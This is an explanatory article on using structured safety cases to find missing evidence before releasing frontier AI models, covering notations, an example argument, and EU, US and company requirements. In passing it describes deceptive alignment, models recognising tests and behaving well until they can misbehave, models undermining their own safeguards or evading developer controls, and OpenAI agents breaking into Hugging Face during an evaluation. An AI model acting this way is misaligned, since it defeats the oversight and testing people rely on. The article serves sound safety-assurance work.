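# Using safety cases to find missing evidence before an AI release

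## What is a safety case, and how is it laid out?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, military aircraft and offshore platforms, usually before a decision that would be hard to undo, such as whether to license a plant. Since 2024, researchers have been adapting the method to large general-purpose AI models. For these models, the decision is mostly whether to release them, to whom, and with what protections.

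A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and the top claim is the one the release decision rests on ("this model, offered in this way, is safe enough"). Evidence is anything the developer can show, such as test results, design documents, expert reports or records of who has access. The argument explains why the evidence, if correct, makes the claim true. Top claims are nearly always too broad to test directly, so the argument breaks them into narrower and narrower claims until evidence can settle each one.

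*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists scope as a further component, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. It also requires the top claim to be about an outcome. "We followed the standard" and "we tested with the best techniques available" are not adequate top claims, because a developer can do both and still have a dangerous system. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, so missing evidence counts against release. Usually, the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or regulator decides on release.

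### Why test results are not yet an argument

Suppose a developer has a model, M, and a three-line test report. M solved 6 of 60 problems in planning laboratory work. It refused 97 of 100 requests for dangerous biological information. Four outside testers spent two weeks testing it and found one way to get around the refusals.

Even if all three results are accurate, they don't settle whether M is safe to release. M's failure on nine problems in ten is reassuring unless the six it solved are the ones that a would-be attacker finds hardest. The refusal rate matters only if M can give help worth refusing. The workaround may be a minor problem or a reason not to release M, depending on whether the developer can detect people using it. The question stays open because nobody has written down which harm is at issue, who would cause it and how, or why a model that fails these problems could not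 help them. Writing this down tends to show that the developer needs tests it never ran, and that some of the ones it did run are irrelevant.

A safety case is easy to confuse with a safety framework, which is a developer's company-wide policy stating which capabilities call for which protections. A safety case covers one system. It can use the framework's thresholds as claims, but showing that the company followed its own policy is not enough. Buhl and colleagues point out that the developer must also explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough to deploy in the chosen way.

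Developers publish a system card alongside a model to report the model's tests and protections. The card may contain most of the evidence that a safety case needs but leave the reader to supply the argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the case for safety in such cards as implicit. Risk reports, of which Anthropic's are the main examples, come closer to a safety case because the developer argues in them about the level of risk from its models.

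### Where the method comes from

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the change as part of a move away from regulation by detailed rules. Instead, the regulator set a goal, and the operator had to show that it had met that goal. The reasoning was that the people who build a plant know best how to make it safe, and that written rules fall behind the technology in a fast-changing industry. Other industries followed, mostly after their own disasters. Offshore oil adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988, and most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

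There is less evidence that safety cases work than six decades of use would suggest. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries adopted them on face validity and that critics are right to ask for robust evidence of their effect. They also cite the official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which showed how a safety case can become mere paperwork. Buhl and colleagues add that practitioners mostly consider the method effective, and that firm evidence is hard to produce given the nature of the risks. But practitioners' opinion of their own method is weak support, and it concerns engineered systems that their designers understand far better than anyone understands a large language model.

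The idea reached AI in 2024. In March, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to organise the argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, in *Safety Cases*. The paper by Buhl and colleagues came out in October. The British government's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute, or AISI, in February 2025) also made safety cases a research programme that year. AISI noted at the time that two developers had already included safety cases in their plans for more capable models. Anthropic called them "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind's would have to be validated by a red team, a group whose job is to attack the safety case.

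AISI thought it was not yet possible to write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024. It set out to write "sketches" instead, in which the author guesses at experimental results that do not exist yet. Its researchers have since contributed to several sketches and templates, including one that argues a model lacks dangerous cyber capability. Feakins and colleagues note in their preprint that none of the AI safety-case work they list had been formally peer reviewed.

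Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledge in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that even the wording of the top claim is unsettled. The founding papers differ widely on how much risk is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability that the system causes a catastrophe during its deployment, with thousands of deaths as one possible measure of catastrophe. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, risk becomes unacceptable at a probability of one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. For a one-year deployment, the two figures differ by a factor of ten thousand. Both are illustrations that neither paper defends, but the choice between them would determine what evidence could be enough, and the format of the argument does not settle that choice.

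### Two notations

A missing step is easy to overlook in a long prose argument because the sentences around it still read smoothly. Two notations address this problem by drawing the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom.

The simpler of the two notations is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), developed by the British safety consultancy Adelard. According to Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, it has only the three elements in its name. A claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". An argument describes the approach to supporting a claim, such as taking the safety of each subsystem in turn. An evidence element refers to a document, such as a reliability analysis, and usually summarises it. Definitions of terms and limits of scope go into the text of the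 claim.

The argument element is optional in CAE. Adelard allows an author to link a claim directly to its support when the step will be obvious to the audience, but this shortcut is easy to misuse. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published cyber template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between. That step needs an argument because it is not obvious whether a model could devise a new kind of attack.

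Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has more elements than CAE. It originated at the University of York in the early 1990s and draws heavily on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on argument. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association, maintains the reference text, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The table compares GSN's elements with CAE's.

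| What the author records | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that can be true or false | Claim | Goal (rectangle) |
| How lower claims support a higher one | Argument (optional) | Strategy (parallelogram, optional) |
| A reference to evidence | Evidence | Solution (circle) |
| Setting, scope, meaning of terms | Text within the claim | Context |
| Something taken as true without support | Text within the claim | Assumption (oval marked A) |
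| Why the author chose this claim or approach | Text in any element | Justification (oval marked J) |
| A claim the author has not yet supported | Nothing beneath the claim | Hollow diamond under the claim |

Lines with solid arrowheads show support, and lines with hollow arrowheads show context. An author who draws a solid arrowhead is asserting that the lower claims, if true, are sufficient to establish the higher one. Loops are forbidden, so a claim cannot support itself through other claims. Context and assumptions apply to everything beneath the point where the author attaches them, while a justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

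Assumptions deserve a reader's suspicion. SCSC defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". In its example, the strategy is to argue that all hazards have been eliminated, and the assumption is that all credible hazards have been identified. If even one was missed, the top claim could still be false, however good the tests below that point are. Adelard mentions legitimate reasons to use an assumption, such as signalling uncertainty or showing that another party deals with the matter, as when a developer relies on its cloud host to guard the model's files. In either case, the support has to come from outside the argument, and a reviewer will want to know where.

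The hollow diamond marks a claim that the author has deliberately left undeveloped. It is useful for work in progress, since anyone can count the diamonds in the diagram. But authors can mark only the gaps they know about, so a claim with an irrelevant test beneath it may have no diamond and look finished.

SCSC acknowledges that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that the argument is true, but the drawing helps a critic identify specific points to challenge. In one of the standard's examples, the designer of a machine has assigned one reliability rating to the primary protection system and a lower one to the secondary system. A reader who sees the two ratings side by side can reasonably ask whether anyone has shown that they suit the hazards, and the designer may have to write a further justification. The 2021 edition of the standard also lets reviewers add such challenges to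 the diagram. In the safety-case literature, such a challenge is called a defeater, a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them may be wrong.

### A short argument with gaps in it

The argument below returns to the imaginary model M and addresses the first line of its test report. It follows a shortened version of the structure that Clymer and colleagues give for showing that a model lacks a capability. The argument uses three terms. A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm with the model, by what route and against what target. A proxy task is a test task that stands in for a harmful activity that nobody can test directly. Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance, through prompting, tools or further training.

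- C1. Offering M to the public through an online interface for twelve months will not give a person without laboratory training a realistic chance of producing a dangerous pathogen.
  - Context: customers cannot retrain M.
  - Assumption: M's files stay on the developer's servers.
  - C2. The threat model covers every realistic route by which M could give such a person that chance.
    - Evidence: report of a workshop with six biosecurity specialists.
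  - C3. M cannot supply the help that any of these routes requires.
    - Argument: by M's failure on proxy tasks.
    - C4. A model that fails the proxy tasks cannot supply that help. ◇
    - C5. M fails the proxy tasks.
      - Evidence: M solved 6 of 60.
    - C6. The testers' elicitation drew out the best performance that customers could get from M.
      - Evidence: log of the prompts that the testers tried over two days.
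  - C7. M will not become more capable during the twelve months.
    - Evidence: the developer's undertaking not to retrain M.

A gap is a claim with no support, or with support that would not establish it even if every test result were correct. C4 has no support at all, as the diamond indicates. Without C4, the score of 6 out of 60 measures only performance on some laboratory puzzles. To fill the gap, the developer might study whether success on the proxy tasks correlates with success at harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty. The original test report contains no such study, and rerunning the 60 problems more carefully would not replace it.

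C6 is in a way worse, because it looks complete. The log may be accurate and still leave open whether a better prompt exists. For this kind of argument, Clymer and colleagues treat supervised fine-tuning, where testers train the model on worked examples of the task, as the gold standard of elicitation. If a model still fails after such training, that is strong evidence that it lacks the ability, at least by the methods the examples cover, and much stronger evidence than two days of prompting can provide.

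C7 has a similar problem. Even if M doesn't change, customers may build better software around it, known as scaffolding, that lets it plan, use tools and correct its own mistakes. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues add a margin for a year of expected progress in scaffolding and prompting. Once actual progress has used up that margin, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

Even C5 is less tidy than it looks. Six successes amount to failure only if somebody fixed the pass mark before the test.

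### Families of argument

The argument about M is an inability argument, which means it is based on the model lacking the capability that the harm requires. Inability arguments are the easiest to make from test results, but they no longer apply once a model has the capability. AISI considered them sufficient for certain severe risks from 2024 models, such as irreversible loss of human control.

In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model is capable of causing harm but claims that protective measures keep the harm unlikely or limited. Clymer and colleagues call their version a control argument. They assume that some users and some copies of the model will try to cause harm using the best strategy available to them, and a red team then tests whether any such strategy gets past the measures.

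A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend. Good behaviour in testing is imperfect evidence for this, because inputs that trigger bad behaviour may be too rare to appear in tests, conditions may differ after release, and a model might be behaving well only until it has a better opportunity to misbehave.

The fourth family of arguments in Clymer and colleagues' paper is deference, in which people rely on the judgment of AI advisers that have earned trust. They expected developers to move through the families in this order as models became more powerful. They also rated sixteen example arguments on practicality, strength and how well they would extend to very powerful systems, and none received the top rating on all three.

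A real safety case would combine arguments from different families. In the same paper's procedure, the developer divides a deployment into subsystems, for instance a model together with a filter that checks its outputs, and argues for the safety of each subsystem separately. The developer then has to look for harms that several subsystems could cause together, because the separate arguments would miss them.

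### Controls before, at and after release

Feakins and colleagues think that most of this AI work uses the term "safety case" without following much of the practice. All three work at York, where GSN originated, so they write as representatives of the older discipline. Their main complaint is that AI researchers start too late, taking a finished model, looking for problems, and calling it safe to deploy when they find none. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and successful test flights are only one of many pieces of evidence in the argument. In the established industries, a safety case starts with development and continues until decommissioning. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss such steps, though only briefly.

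An example argument in GSN shows the alternative. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system (one at or beyond the level of today's most advanced models) does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. Context elements define the terms. Catastrophic impact might mean large-scale, irreversible physical damage, and the operational context might be a public interface or a piece of critical transport infrastructure. The argument then takes hazardous events one at a time. The example covers two, which are output that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, where, roughly, a model behaves well under observation while pursuing aims of its own. A separate marker on the diagram shows where confidence is needed that the list of hazards is complete, the same concern as C2 above.

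Each hazard has a claim under it that its risk is "sufficiently controlled". That claim is divided into three more, which state that the developer put sufficient controls in place during development, at deployment and after deployment. For weapons-related output, the first control is filtering the relevant material out of the training data. Further claims cover later training to suppress what the model has learned anyway, written rules for its behaviour, and checks on who may have access. After release, monitoring has to detect anything the earlier controls miss.

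A developer who adopted this layout would have to produce evidence that pre-launch tests cannot provide, such as records of how it chose and cleaned the training data. The layout also makes it easy to see when the argument depends entirely on evidence from one stage. This is an improvement over an argument like the one about M, which includes nothing about how the developer built the model.

The branch on deceptive alignment is weaker, as the diagram shows. It includes two published definitions of the term with an instruction to choose one, so the claim has no fixed meaning until someone does. One supporting claim is that studying the model's internal workings has improved understanding of its situational awareness. The evidence would include how often the model recognised that it was being tested. This recognition, known as evaluation awareness, can make the model's behaviour in the test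 unrepresentative. A low rate would make the other test results more credible, but would not itself act as a control.

The evidence in both branches consists of placeholders, such as "an X% decrease" in harmful outputs compared with earlier models as a result of filtering the training data. Placeholders are reasonable in an illustration, and a developer could fill in the numbers. But a decrease alone, whatever its size, does not establish that a risk is sufficiently controlled. If an earlier model often gave dangerous answers, a model that gives them 80% less often may still be too dangerous to release. In the established practice that the paper proposes to import, the risk that remains after all the protective measures is called the residual risk, and a named risk owner must decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. The diagram has no box for how much residual risk would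 be acceptable, so even with every X filled in, the evidence would not establish that the risk is "sufficiently controlled".

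## What do laws, codes and company policies require a developer to show?

A claim that a risk is "sufficiently controlled" has to be judged against a standard from outside the argument. The obvious sources are the law, codes of practice and the developer's own published policy, but much of what they require has little to do with the level of risk.

### Process, disclosure and outcome

Laws, codes and company policies set three kinds of conditions. A process condition requires the developer to do something, such as test the imaginary model M for dangerous biological knowledge before release. A disclosure condition requires it to tell somebody, for instance by publishing the results. An outcome condition requires the risk from releasing M to be acceptable, so it is about the world rather than the developer's conduct.

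M's three-line test report meets the process condition, and posting it online meets the disclosure condition. The developer would still meet both conditions if M had solved all 60 laboratory problems instead of 6, because it would still have run the tests and published the results. The outcome condition is harder to meet because test results alone don't establish how risky a release is. The developer has to argue from the results to the risk, using claims such as C4 (that a model which fails the proxy tasks cannot supply the help an attacker needs). Buhl and colleagues treat "safe enough" and "does not pose unacceptable risk" as interchangeable, so an outcome condition is more or less the top claim of a safety case.

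A demanding process condition may still force a developer to produce evidence that a safety case would need anyway, and a condition that uses a word like "adequate" calls for a small argument about the quality of the tests. But a developer can meet every process and disclosure condition it faces without arguing that the model is safe to release.

### The European Union's act and code

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models adequately secure. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to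 enforce them since August 2026.

Article 55 comes closest to requiring an outcome where it requires providers to "mitigate" risks, but it doesn't specify how far a risk must be reduced. A provider that has halved a risk has therefore mitigated it, however much risk remains.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Signing is voluntary. A provider can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the act, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories commit to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. This is an outcome condition, but each signatory writes its own definition of "acceptable".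 For each risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also justify why decisions based on those tiers keep the risk acceptable.

It must also add a safety margin in case the assessment is wrong. The testers may have failed to draw out the model's best performance, the model may become more capable after the assessment, or users may find a way around the protections. The first two are the weak points of claims C6 and C7 in the argument about M.

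The code's standard for evaluations is also relevant to C4. An evaluation needs internal validity, meaning its result is true of the test setting, and external validity, meaning the result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere. Others must be able to reproduce the evaluation, and the elicitation effort must match what realistic misusers could manage. A developer that took external validity seriously could hardly leave a hollow diamond under C4, since C4 is the claim that failure on the proxy tasks carries over to the real activity.

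Finally, each signatory sends the AI Office a report on the model, with its reasons for proceeding. These include a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. In effect, the code requires a top claim, an argument, evidence and a scope, though a signatory could write these as ordinary prose and need not call the document a safety case.

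### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since January 2026 and is mostly a disclosure law. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risk, and must summarise its assessments in a report when it releases a new frontier model. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. This definition only determines which risks the developer has to write about. The act sets no maximum probability for such an incident, so a developer could meet its duty to disclose by accurately reporting an alarming risk.

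The act can also impose an outcome condition indirectly, because it penalises a developer for breaking its own framework. If a company's framework includes a promise not to deploy a model with unacceptable risk, that promise gains some legal force. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and say it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. This creates a poor incentive, because developers can reduce their risk of a penalty by promising less.

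New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and resembles California's law. The stronger bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and a developer would have needed something like a safety case to show that it had complied. Amendments that followed Governor Kathy Hochul's negotiations with the legislature removed that prohibition. Neither state's law requires a safety case by name.

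### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has two overlapping policies. One of them, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is meant to serve as both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels" unless further measures reduce the risk. It also promises, in wording close to the code's, to document why the risks are acceptable and when that justification might stop holding.

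What OpenAI means by "acceptable" is less clear. The company considers the scale and probability of harm, compares the model with its risk tiers, adds "appropriate safety margins" and weighs whether the safeguards are sufficient. Test results inform the decision, which also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Two reviewers with the same evidence could reach opposite conclusions, and the condition gives no way to determine which was right, though it may fairly describe how such decisions are made.

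OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because better scaffolding and prompting can add to its abilities. This concession has a large effect on inability arguments, which need an upper bound. M's score of 6 out of 60 shows that M can solve at least those six problems, but the developer wants to claim that M cannot do much more. The safety margin has to cover that gap, and its size is again a matter of judgement. OpenAI does say that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. A safety case should likewise put the burden of proof on the developer to show that the model is below the threshold.

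Coverage is also uneven. The framework names four systemic risks: cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for all of them except manipulation, where its work is still at an early stage. It thinks measures such as monitoring after release may suit that risk better than tests beforehand. Even if that is right, the framework requires OpenAI to judge residual risk before it deploys a model, when some of the most relevant evidence on manipulation would not exist yet.

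OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company handles the most severe risks, including where its approach goes beyond the law. It tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, with two thresholds for each. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. For a Critical model, safeguards must meet that standard during development too.

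The two frameworks set very different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Yet its upper two biological tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. The lower of these tiers covers models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

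A developer could therefore use the same tests for both policies but would need a separate argument for each. Suppose a model does not help novices and gives experts only minor help, which puts it in the governance framework's lowest tier. This might be good evidence that the model would not enable an attack that kills thousands, but much weaker evidence that it would not enable one that kills 51. The claim about the smaller attack needs its own threat model and possibly its own tests.

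Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of OpenAI's leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two reports that the group reviews. A Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report covers the design of the protections and the evidence that they work. Together, the reports could hold most of the material for an inability argument or a safeguards argument. At one point, the framework uses the phrase "Safeguards case" for an argument that must hold up if a model proves able to undermine its own protections.

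According to the same summary, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the situation had really changed, announce the adjustment and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even with these constraints, safeguards that were insufficient in March could become sufficient in April because a competitor had released a system with weaker ones, without any new evidence about OpenAI's own model.

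### From an aspiration to a company process

OpenAI began to rewrite the framework in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI also disclosed preliminary evidence, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that its forthcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company had specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard, which it had not yet done. OpenAI therefore had to write the standard before anyone could argue that Astra met it.

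On September 29, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" but doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, citing the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. The guidelines did not cover internal or external deployment, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its practices.

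Seven weeks later, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before it goes to outside customers. This is the clearest use of the term "safety case" in the laws, codes and policies discussed here, but it is OpenAI's own account of an internal process that it can change at any time. The rewritten Preparedness Framework had apparently not come out by early December.

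### Anthropic's policy

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, takes a different approach. It centres on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's plans for protections, and on Risk Reports. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

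This complicates the division into three kinds, because Anthropic has to disclose an argument about risk. Publishing the argument lets critics find its gaps, which publishing only a table of scores would not. But a duty to publish an argument is weaker than a duty to have a successful one. Under the new version, Anthropic could publish a report concluding that the risk is too high and still continue if a competitor was close behind.

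The table sets the conditions side by side.

| Where the condition comes from | What the developer must do or show | Kind | What is left undefined | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risk, report incidents | Process and disclosure | How far to "mitigate"; "adequate" security | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Proceed only if systemic risks are acceptable, and justify this | Outcome | "Acceptable" | The developer, whose report goes to the AI Office |
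| California's SB 53 (New York's RAISE Act is similar) | Publish a framework, follow it, report on new models | Disclosure | What counts as breaking the framework | The state's attorney general |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | Publish Risk Reports; pause in some circumstances | Mainly disclosure | How large a lead is "significant" | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | Outcome | "Sufficiently minimize" | OpenAI's leadership, with advisers and a board committee |
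| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Keep residual risk within "acceptable levels" | Outcome | "Acceptable levels"; "appropriate" margins | OpenAI, with its advisers |

Where the condition is about outcomes, the developer makes the first judgement of whether it has met the condition, and usually the last.

### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and their colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI measured how much the developers commit to in their policies. They scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% on a criterion means the framework does not mention the matter, and 100% means an exemplary commitment. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere had the lowest score at 8%.

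The totals are low partly because the companies were scored against a standard that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. Much of the shortfall is therefore in things that at least one competitor has already promised to do.

The most revealing result for safety cases is on risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. None of the twelve reached 25% on it. Under the criteria, a company could describe its tolerance in words or as a scenario rather than as a number, but most used terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching any measurable condition.

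Without the missing tolerance, a developer cannot show that its protections are strong enough. In the approach that Stelling and colleagues use as a benchmark, a developer sets thresholds in pairs. If a model's measured capability reaches one threshold, the measured effectiveness of the protections has to reach the other. For example, a developer might decide that once a model can help novices with a known pathogen, its safeguards must stop a stated share of determined attempts to get that help. The developer then has to model how the harm would come about and show that protections of that strength keep the residual risk below the tolerance.

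The frameworks did little better on protections. Their median score was 21% for risk treatment, which covers choosing protections in advance and verifying that they work. Companies tended to promise to develop protections without saying what they would be. Stelling and colleagues conclude that developers may be unable to demonstrate that their thresholds and protections are set at the right level. In a safety case, the claim that the protections are sufficient would have no support, and a reviewer could see this before the developer had tested anything.

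There are good reasons not to rely on the individual scores. The study assesses what companies wrote rather than what they do, and it gives credit for having a process even if the process is badly designed. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Other assessments rank the companies differently, and Anthropic has replaced the version of its framework that the study scored. The finding on risk tolerance is more reliable, because it holds for all twelve companies and anyone can check it by looking for a number or scenario in the frameworks.

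The study also shows that developers who write their own conditions can remove them. Elon Musk's company xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but left them out of the final version in August 2025. Its model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. It is unclear whether these results led xAI to remove the thresholds, but if the draft had been binding, the company would have had to explain them.

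Some of the vagueness is more innocent, because nobody has agreed on a better standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that in ordinary risk management an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses any particular risk. One example it gives of a safety goal is that no single failure shall cause loss of life. An engineer can design to that goal, and a reviewer can check the design against it. But the international standards specific to AI mostly address systems built for narrow tasks, and there is no stable scientific consensus on frontier models to replace them with. The paper lists ISO/IEC 42001 as mainly for narrow AI, yet OpenAI cites it among the standards that inform its governance framework.

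### Proposals for common standards

Several proposals from late 2026 would replace company-by-company conditions with shared ones. None had become law by early December.

The draft federal bill that Anthropic showed to members of the US Congress in October has the most precise threshold for blocking a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account of the confidential text. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damages. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

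That condition reverses the burden of proof in a safety case, although it resembles an outcome condition. Under the draft, the government could stop a release only after somebody had found an imminent danger, so gaps in the evidence would favour release. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the text, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

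On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It proposes legislation in five areas: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and the overall pace of development. Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a company with access like that of an employee. On the overall pace, Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei wants the law to stop companies from training or deploying increasingly capable systems unless they meet corresponding safety standards. That would put the burden back on the developer. Whether developers would also have to make an argument about risk would depend on how the standards were written, since a standard can consist entirely of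 tests to run. Some critics consider the plan too weak in any form. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Representative Greg Casar calls for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) adds that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

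OpenAI proposes using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to locate the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower figure means better prediction. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each piece that came next. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

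Perplexity is easy to compute, which is an advantage in a trigger for closer scrutiny, but it would be a weak basis for a shared condition. Its value depends on the text used and on how a model's software divides that text into pieces. The Greek outlet Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. In any case, perplexity could be used only to decide when a developer must show that its safeguards are sufficient, not as evidence that they are.

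OpenAI has also called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", which safety cases lack, and agreed baselines for the rigour of safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The commentator thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body by early 2027 that could write such standards, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. With a shared definition of good evidence, a reviewer could reject a two-day log of prompts without first having to win an argument about elicitation.

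The proposal would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Mint quotes OpenAI as conceding that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". Infocom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play, so a developer might still judge its own safety case.

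## How does a developer get from a required condition to a list of capability tests?

A promise to keep risk within "acceptable levels" names no tests. A developer can still derive tests from it by working backwards. It writes down what would have to be true for the promise to hold, then what that depends on, and stops when it reaches something an experiment could settle. The results it already has come last, because a developer that begins with them tends to write claims that fit them. The procedure has eight steps:

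1. Restate the condition as a claim, with the deployment, users and period it covers.
2. List the threat models that could make the claim false.
3. For each threat model, find the steps that the attacker could not take without the model.
4. Choose proxy tasks that stand in for those steps.
5. Before anyone runs the tests, fix the result that would refute the claim.
6. Set the elicitation effort by what the attacker could manage.
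7. List the evidence in hand beside each claim.
8. Mark every claim that has no evidence, or has evidence that would not establish it.

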